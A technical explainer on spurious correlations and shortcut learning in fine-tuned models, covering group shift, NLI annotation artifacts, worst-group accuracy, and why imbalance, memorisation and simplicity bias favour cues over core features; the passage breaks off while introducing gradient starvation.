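# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models

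## Background: core attributes, spurious attributes and groups

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and an incidental property of the input that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a property has learned a shortcut. It scores well when new data preserve the link and fails on inputs where the link breaks. The problem affects image recognition, medical diagnosis and text. In language models, it often appears after fine-tuning on labelled text, for example when a filter for toxic comments learns to treat the mere mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity.

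Han and Tsvetkov (2021) built a small artificial task called TextLen to test the remedy named in the title of their paper, *Influence Tuning*. In this task, BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has to tell short texts from long ones. Han and Tsvetkov took 1,500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a corpus of news text, and split them equally into a short class and a long class. They trimmed each sentence to a random length drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 15 for the short class or 25 for the long class. Then they added a word to the front of each sentence. For short sentences, the word was "Negative." with 90% probability and "Positive." otherwise; for long sentences, these probabilities were reversed. In the 500 test sentences, the prefix agrees with the class only half the time, so it carries no information about the class.

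After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT classified every training sentence correctly but only 76.00% of the test sentences, on average over five runs. When the data did not contain the one-word prefix, it classified 84.96% of the test sentences correctly.

In TextLen, text length is the core attribute, the property the label should depend on. The prefix token is the spurious attribute, or cue, which predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, and TextLen has four groups.

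| Label | Prefix | Kind of group | Training sentences | A rule that reads only the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | "Negative." | Majority | 675 | Always right |
| Short | "Positive." | Minority | 75 | Always wrong |
| Long | "Positive." | Majority | 675 | Always right |
| Long | "Negative." | Minority | 75 | Always wrong |

The cue agrees with the label in majority groups but not in minority groups. The majority fraction, the share of training examples in majority groups, is 1,350 out of 1,500, or 90%. A rule that uses only the prefix is therefore 90% accurate on the training set, 50% on the test set and 0% on the minority groups.

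BERT's 76% accuracy is well above 50%, so it did learn something about length, but an average makes it hard to tell how much. Half of the test sentences belong to minority groups, and accuracy on the other half cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on the minority groups was at least 52%. It was at most 76% if BERT did at least as well where the prefix helped as where it misled.

### Fine-tuning and the average loss

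Fine-tuning takes a model trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller labelled set. For classification, the engineer adds a classification head. In BERT, this is a single linear layer that turns the vector for the whole input into one score per class. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

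Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For one of BERT's 768-by-768 matrices, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable parameters from 589,824 to 12,288. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the vectors that the frozen model produces. Researchers use linear probes to train with little compute and to find out what information those vectors contain.

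The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The training objective weights every example equally, so TextLen's minority groups together carry only a tenth of the weight, and using the prefix improves training accuracy. Suppose the lengths follow their two bell curves exactly. The best rule that uses length alone has a cutoff of 20 and gets about 89% right in both training and test. A rule that also uses the prefix can do better on the training data by classifying a text as long from about 16.5 upwards after "Positive." and only from about 23.5 upwards after "Negative." This rule gets about 95% right on data like the training set, but about 81% on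 the balanced test and about 64% on the minority groups. Its test accuracy is eight points below that of the length-only rule, close to the nine points that BERT lost. Much of BERT's drop may therefore come from the objective itself and would also occur in a perfect learner with the same objective.

No rule based on length and prefix scores much beyond 95% on the training set, but BERT scores 100%. BERT is overparameterised here, meaning it is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. It most likely memorised the remaining sentences, using details of each one that don't help with any other.

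### Groups and group shift

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the problem a mathematical form that later work has kept. Each input has a label $y$ from a set $\mathcal{Y}$ and a spurious attribute $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$. Every pair $(a, y)$ defines a group, so there are $m = |\mathcal{A}| \times |\mathcal{Y}|$ groups. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. The training data come from one mixture of these distributions, with proportions $p_g$. The possible test distributions are all the other mixtures:

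$$Q = \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

A group shift is a change from the proportions $p$ to other proportions $q$ while each $P_g$ stays the same. In TextLen, $p$ is (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05), with groups in the table's order, and $q$ is 0.25 for every group.

There are infinitely many such mixtures, but a trainer who fears the worst of them needs to look at only $m$ numbers. The expected loss under $Q$ is a weighted average of the expected losses on the groups, with weights $q_g$. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst group. The worst case over all mixtures is therefore always a single group:

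$$\sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))] = \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))]$$

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, define the worst-group loss in the same way.

The same argument applies to accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A model with 78% accuracy on its worst group has an expected accuracy of at least 78% on any mixture of the defined groups. This lower bound doesn't account for cues that nobody thought of when defining the groups, or for changes in the texts within a group. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because the worst group is often rare. A test set of TextLen's size has about 125 sentences per group, and a measured accuracy of 60% on that many sentences has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

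Sagawa and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the group of every training example, but that the model is not given this information at test time. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

### Datasets with known cues

Unlike TextLen's deliberate cue, the cues that drew researchers to the problem in text got into the data by accident. The best-known case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. To build two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis for each label.

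Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers wrote hypotheses in predictable patterns, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". For a neutral hypothesis they often added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailed one they used a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog. A simple classifier that never saw the premise labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 34% to 35% for always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the problem to how the examples are distributed, since the artifacts don't make any single example wrong, and the group-shift setting later formalized this diagnosis.

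Newer models learn the same patterns. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-Small reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, against 89.4% with both sentences. The hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test sets into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, though some of the hard examples may be hard for other reasons.

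Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups, using the four negation words in the hypothesis as the spurious cue. They made their own split because the official test set is scored only through a leaderboard, which doesn't report accuracy per group. Their training set has 206,175 examples, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the count for each group.

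| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |

About 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. But such hypotheses make up only 7% of the data, and most contradictions contain no negation word, whereas every TextLen sentence has a prefix. A model can therefore do badly on hypotheses with negation words with little effect on its average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with ERM until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, and it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The worst group is not always the smallest. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples with negation, although entailed examples with negation are rarer.

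Word overlap is another cue in the same data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." A third of the pairs test word overlap alone. In another third, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the final third, that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit.

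BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On each of the three parts of HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People recruited online by McCoy and colleagues also found HANS fairly hard, but they scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs, showing no bias towards either answer. The non-entailed half of HANS consists of many examples of a single group that is a minority in MultiNLI.

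The CivilComments version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that change between training and use, contains 450,000 comments on online articles, 269,038 of them for training. At least ten crowd workers judged the toxicity of each comment. The spurious attribute is the mention of an identity, regardless of who wrote the comment, and relying on it does more obvious social harm. The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White, which combine with the two toxicity labels to make 16 groups. These groups fit the formalism only loosely, since a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group and is left out of the worst-group figure.

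The same comparisons include two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains celebrity faces. The label is blond or dark hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. An image model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

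These benchmarks are all still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as widely used benchmarks, and *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, includes HANS and CivilComments in its experiments.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They brought together failures that researchers had described as dataset bias, covariate shift and other problems, and noted that animal psychologists had long known the same phenomenon as unintended cue learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons, but the training images showed stars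 only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. No test on images with the old layout could have revealed this, because rules based on shape and position give the same answers there.

Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe four kinds of spurious cue in text: single words, overlap between two texts, the position of an answer within a passage, and style. Their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, deals mainly with fine-tuned models of under a billion parameters.

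Geirhos and colleagues also observed that people choose the intended rule. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. Text length is therefore a spurious attribute in SNLI, but it is the core attribute in TextLen.

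## Why imbalanced groups favour the shortcut

Imbalanced groups push a model towards the cue in two ways. First, as TextLen shows, even an ideal learner would use the cue, because it improves accuracy on the training data. For TextLen, a short formula gives the size of this effect at any majority fraction. Second, a large model can memorise the few examples that contradict the cue, after which those examples no longer push it towards the core attribute.

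### The best rule for the training data

Assume again that TextLen's lengths follow their two bell curves exactly. The evidence that a text of length $x$ belongs to the long class is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which works out to $0.625(x-20)$. Each extra word adds 0.625 units of evidence. The prefix adds or subtracts a fixed amount that depends only on the majority fraction $p$:

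$$\ln\frac{P(\text{long} \mid x, \text{prefix})}{P(\text{short} \mid x, \text{prefix})} = 0.625\,(x-20) \pm \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The sign is plus after "Positive." and minus after "Negative." The best rule answers "long" whenever the total is above zero. At a majority fraction of 90%, the prefix contributes ln 9, or about 2.2 units, which equals the effect of 3.5 words (2.2 divided by 0.625). This produces the earlier cutoffs of about 16.5 and 23.5 words.

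The table repeats the calculation for other majority fractions. The figures are approximate and come from the assumed distributions, not from measurements of a trained model.

| Majority fraction | Shift of the cutoff | Accuracy on the training mix | Accuracy on majority groups | Accuracy on minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 75% | 1.8 words | 91% | 95% | 79% |
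| 90% | 3.5 words | 95% | 98% | 64% |
| 99% | 7.4 words | 99% | Over 99% | 28% |

As the imbalance grows, the best rule becomes more accurate on the training mix but less accurate on the minority groups. Above a majority fraction of about 96%, it gets more than half of the minority examples wrong, because the prefix then shifts the cutoff by more than the five words that separate an average text from the unshifted cutoff of 20. Collecting more data with the same group proportions doesn't help, because the shift depends on those proportions and not on the size of the groups. Giving every group equal weight in the loss should help, because the best rule then uses a cutoff of 20 after either prefix, as it does when the majority fraction is 50%.

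### Large models can undo reweighting

In large models, equal weights often don't have this effect. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the paper on group DRO, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes with a reweighted loss. The reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so every group counts equally.

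The CelebA experiments used a ResNet, a standard image network, with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks made no training errors, but they misclassified more than 60% of the blond men, their worst group, in the test set. The Waterbirds experiments used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. With 90 combinations, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit the training set perfectly had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew.

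Under standard training (ERM), worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so these results do not show that standard training gets worse as models grow. Small models did well only with reweighting, and that benefit disappeared as model size increased.

### Counting the exceptions

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, each with a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$ that are either 1 or −1. An input consists of 200 numbers. Half of them are core features, scattered around $y$ with variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the other half are spurious features, scattered around $a$ with variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$. Apart from the majority fraction, the quantity of interest is the spurious-core information ratio:

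$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

A high ratio means the input shows the spurious attribute more clearly than the core attribute. The standard setting has a majority fraction of 0.9 and variances of 100 for the core attribute and 1 for the spurious attribute, so the ratio is 100. The classifier is again a reweighted logistic regression on random combinations of the inputs, and using more combinations makes the model larger.

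The simulation reproduced the pattern seen with images. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, for a small model and levelled off at around 55% for very large ones. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, increasing model size no longer made worst-group error worse.

They explain the result by how much a model has to memorise. To fit all 3,000 examples, a model needs a general rule and must memorise the exceptions to it. If the rule is to follow the cue, the only exceptions are the 300 minority examples, because the average of the 100 spurious features gives $a$ almost without error. If the rule is to follow the core features, there are about 476 exceptions, because the average of those features has a variance of 1 and falls on the wrong side of zero about 16% of the time. The cue therefore leaves fewer examples to memorise. With balanced groups,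 it would leave 1,500, while the core features would still leave about 476. By this count, the cue leaves fewer exceptions only when the majority fraction is above about 84%.

The experimental results broadly match the count. With balanced groups, large models did better on the worst group than any small model, and the harm from increasing model size grew with the majority fraction. Large models did worse than small ones only when the information ratio was 1 or more. The count gives a turning point near a ratio of 2 when the majority fraction is 0.9.

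A rule can also combine both attributes. In TextLen, the prefix alone leaves 150 exceptions and length alone about 158, but the best rule combines them and leaves about 76. By the same kind of calculation, the combined rule for the simulation leaves about 210 exceptions and would get about 54% of the minority examples wrong, close to the 55% that Sagawa and colleagues measured in their largest models. The match may be partly luck, since a model fitted to 3,000 noisy examples won't follow the ideal rule exactly. But the rule with the fewest exceptions is the most accurate one on the unweighted training data, so the large models behaved much as if nobody had reweighted the groups.

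### The minimum-norm argument

For linear models, there is a mathematical reason why training favours fewer exceptions. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually points its weights in the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest example. Up to scale, this is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

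$$\min_{w} \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The group weights don't appear in this problem. Reweighting changes how much each example's loss counts during training, but if a model can push every loss towards zero, its parameters converge to the same direction with or without the weights. Subsampling discards majority examples and so removes some of the constraints, which makes it a remedy in theory.

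To model memorisation explicitly, Sagawa and colleagues then gave each input one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. A model can therefore correct its answer on one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which barely affects its answers on the others. Each correction adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared norm of the weights, so the norm measures how much the model has memorised.

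Two propositions compare the cost of relying on each feature. Proposition 1 shows that some model can fit all the data with the cue and no core feature at a squared norm below the first bound. Proposition 2 shows that every model that fits the data with the core feature and no cue has a squared norm above the second:

$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|_2^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|_2^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

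Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total number of examples, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is roughly the squared length of a noise vector, and the $\gamma$ terms are constants. The norm needed to fit the data using the cue grows only with $n_{\min}$, while the norm needed using the core feature grows with $n$, because a noisy core feature is misleading on a constant fraction of all examples. If the minority groups are a small enough share of the data, using the cue gives the smaller norm.

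Theorem 1 extends the argument to models that mix the features. It states that, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier very probably has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. The conditions are severe:

- At most one training example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, and there are at least 100 such examples, so the training set has more than 200,000 examples.
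- The core feature has a variance of at least 1.
- The spurious feature has a variance of at most $1/(16 \ln(100\, n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. For a dataset of that size, the limit is below 0.004.
- The noise satisfies $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, trained with reweighting. When the minority share is exactly one in 2,001, the core variance is 1 and the cue is noiseless, this model's worst-group error falls below one quarter as the dataset grows. TextLen, with one minority example in ten, is far outside the theorem's range. The proof establishes that the mechanism exists, but the evidence that it operates at milder imbalances comes from the simulation.

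### When the core attribute settles the label

The core attribute is noisy in TextLen and in the simulation, but in other tasks it determines the label completely, as hair colour does in CelebA. In those tasks, an ideal learner doesn't need the cue, and a rule based on the core attribute has no exceptions, so the arguments so far predict no shortcut.

Language models can learn a shortcut even when it has more exceptions than the intended feature. Han and Tsvetkov fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 sentences whose label depended only on whether the main verb had the "-ing" form. The opening article ("the" or "a") also matched the label in all but 0.3% of them, or about 15 sentences. BERT classified 75.33% of the test sentences correctly, not far above the 66.7% it would have scored from the article alone. The number of exceptions cannot explain this result, because the verb form had none.

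Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for an explanation for such easy tasks. In the simplest case, where the core feature equals the label and the cue has two values, the data form four points and the max-margin classifier ignores the cue. Real core features are less tidy, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit many examples with them than to fit a few. It can keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority and fitting only the minority with the core features. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They also describe a statistical skew, which arises because training stops before gradient descent reaches the max-margin solution. They proved that linear models on such easy tasks don't rely on the cue when both skews are absent.

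The scale of the cue also matters. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features: the label, a cue that agreed with it 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. They multiplied the cue by 10, so it needed only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The model fitted the training set perfectly. When the cue agreed with the label in only 10% of the test data, accuracy fell below 40%, even though the label was one of the inputs. The model got about 90% of examples right in the majority group, where the cue agreed with the label, and about 30% in the minority group, where it didn't.

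Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature when the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, the number of features is large compared with the number of minority examples, and the scale of the cue is large enough. They stress that their model has fewer parameters than training examples, so it isn't overparameterised in the usual sense. But it has about three times as many parameters as minority examples, and it only needs to memorise those. Training only a small part of a model may therefore give little protection against the shortcut. For example, a linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has fewer input weights than TextLen has training sentences, but about five times as many weights as there are minority sentences.

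The clearest test of memorisation's role is in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), which trained the same linear model with and without noise specific to each example. In both cases, the model learned the cue first because the cue had the larger scale by design. Without the noise, the model could reduce its remaining loss on the minority examples only by using the core feature, and it ended up classifying both groups correctly. With the noise, it reached zero training loss by memorising the minority examples and kept relying on the cue.

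Their Theorem 2.2 shows that, in the limit of a large dataset and a vanishing penalty on the weights, a model that cannot memorise relies only on the core feature. If the model can memorise and the cue is strong enough, the probability that its answer on a new example follows the cue approaches 1. A majority fraction of just over 50.1% is enough, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' theorem requires about 2,000 majority examples for each minority one. The gap shows that a model's reliance on the cue depends heavily on how easily it learns the cue, not only on how often the cue is right.

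Neural networks show signs of the same process. During fine-tuning on TextLen, Han and Tsvetkov tracked how much more a sentence's prediction was influenced by training sentences with the same prefix than by those of the same class with the other prefix. The difference was largest early on, then fell, but stayed above the level of a model trained without the prefix. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons, and attributes the network's poor test accuracy on minority groups to that memorisation.

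### Theories that disagree about size

In theory, larger models are not always worse for minority groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, later proved that overparameterisation always improves predictions for the minority group in regression on random features. In their setting, inputs from both groups look the same, and only the relation between input and output differs. The model has no visible cue to use, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about memorisation. They had started with an ordinary linear model, in which overparameterisation hurt the minority group when the signal was strong, but changed to random features because that result didn't match published experiments.

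*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) finds that the effect of model size is less uniform. Error on the minority group can peak at different model sizes, depending on the ratio of features to examples, and some differences between groups remain no matter how large the model is.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give the most detailed theory of ordinary ERM in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setup, the label is a number that depends only on the core features, plus noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core features. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious features, they replace an input's core features with unrelated ones and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come from the spurious features.

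Linear regression with more examples than features and no penalty on its weights learns no spurious correlation on average. But a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' squared norm to the loss, shrinks the weight on the core features, and correlated spurious features partly compensate. For example, suppose one core and one spurious feature have a correlation of 0.8, as two-valued attributes do when they agree 90% of the time. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1, ridge regression lowers the core weight from 1 to about 0.81 and raises the spurious weight from 0 to about 0.14.

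Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the cue is still rising. The test data here have the same correlations as the training data. An engineer who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the cue. (In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty did help large models, but only together with reweighting.)

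The second main theorem connects this to model size. A heavily overparameterised random-features model gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. Such a model therefore learns the cue where plain linear regression would not. Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also kept using the cue when the penalty was almost zero. None of these models was pretrained, which limits how far the theory applies to fine-tuning.

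### What pretraining changes

A pretrained language model starts with features that already capture much of the core attribute, so it may need fewer minority examples to learn the intended rule. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text. They fine-tuned on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, where word overlap is a misleading cue. For paraphrase recognition, they fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs and tested on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

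| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Accuracy on HANS rose with pretraining, model size and the amount of pretraining text. Tu and colleagues traced the gain to minority examples in the fine-tuning data. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, more than McCoy and colleagues had counted. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. Pretraining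 had helped the models generalise from rare counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples in the fine-tuning data.

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI's development set stopped improving after about five epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on the minority examples in that set kept rising until about the tenth. This is further evidence against pure memorisation, because memorising the minority examples in the training set would not have improved accuracy on new ones. An engineer who stops training when average accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early for the minority groups.

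A few hundred minority examples are not always enough. Quora Question Pairs contains 247 counterexamples, pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings, yet no model trained on it reached even 50% on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suggest that this pattern needs more examples because it is harder. When they trained models on the same kind of data as each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples. HANS is built from a handful of templates, while PAWS has longer sentences with more complex grammar. The number of minority examples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern, so no single majority fraction is a safe threshold for every dataset.

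In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of image and language models trained with ERM. Larger pretrained BERT models did better on the worst group of MultiNLI, while size neither helped nor hurt BERT models trained from scratch. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' results, in which larger size hurt worst-group performance under reweighting.

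LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned five pretrained BERT models with 4.4 million to 109 million parameters, along with several image models. They trained for longer than usual to allow overfitting to appear. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy if a suitable method was used to balance the classes (equal numbers of examples per label, not per group). The gain from size was up to 40 percentage points among models that didn't fit the training set completely, and up to 12 among those that did. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable balancing method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

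No BERT model fitted all of MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy there rose strongly with model size. On CivilComments, it fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit every training example, and without suitable balancing the decline was the most severe in the study. LaBonte and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two datasets. BERT-base has about 500 parameters for each training example in MultiNLI and still doesn't fit them all, so having far more parameters than training examples doesn't guarantee a perfect fit. It does fit the far smaller TextLen set, so the memorisation argument probably applies best to small fine-tuning sets. The largest models tested have roughly 350 million parameters, and the experiments don't show how far the benefits of pretraining extend in models with many billions.

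## Which cue a language model prefers when several predict the label

Counting exceptions can decide between two rules only if they make different numbers of mistakes on the training data. Suppose every passage of code in a training set is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. A rule that recognises code and a rule that recognises Spanish both fit this data perfectly. The majority fraction is 100%, and the average loss favours neither rule. Trained models still tend to follow one of the two, and researchers can often predict which.

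The early explanations came from small networks and artificial data. They rest on two ideas from around 2020, simplicity bias and gradient starvation.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find a simple rule even when a more complex one fits at least as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. The paper builds inputs out of separate numbers, each of which predicts the label by itself. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them and the classifier needs only one piece. In a $k$-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in $k$ separate bands, so the classifier needs $k-1$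 pieces.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. They measured how well the network then ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one linear feature and many 5-slabs, shuffling the linear feature lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the slabs at once left it at 1, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

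The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when the photograph was the only cue.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs have a linear coordinate equal to the label $y$ (1 or −1), a 3-slab coordinate, and noise in all the others. The first training step already shows why the linear coordinate wins. From small random weights, the update to the weight on coordinate $x_i$ is roughly proportional to the average product of that coordinate and the label:

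$$\Delta w_i \propto \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$$

For the linear coordinate, this average is 1. In the 3-slab, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or 1. If those two values are equally common, they cancel and the average is 0. The weight on the linear coordinate therefore grows at once, while the weight on the slab stays near its random starting value. After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies almost every example correctly. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a sufficient margin, so little loss remains to drive further learning.

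Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one is more accurate. In another experiment, a noisy linear feature could predict the label 95% of the time, and every 7-slab feature could predict it perfectly. The networks' test accuracy was 94% to 95%, and it fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the linear feature. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong, probably by memorising them, without learning the slabs.

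Applying this to real shortcuts also requires assuming that spurious features are usually the simpler ones, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. That assumption is plausible for a prefix token, which a model can detect from one word in a fixed position.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation explains why it may never learn the other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing down the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) applied it to features that a network learns at different speeds.

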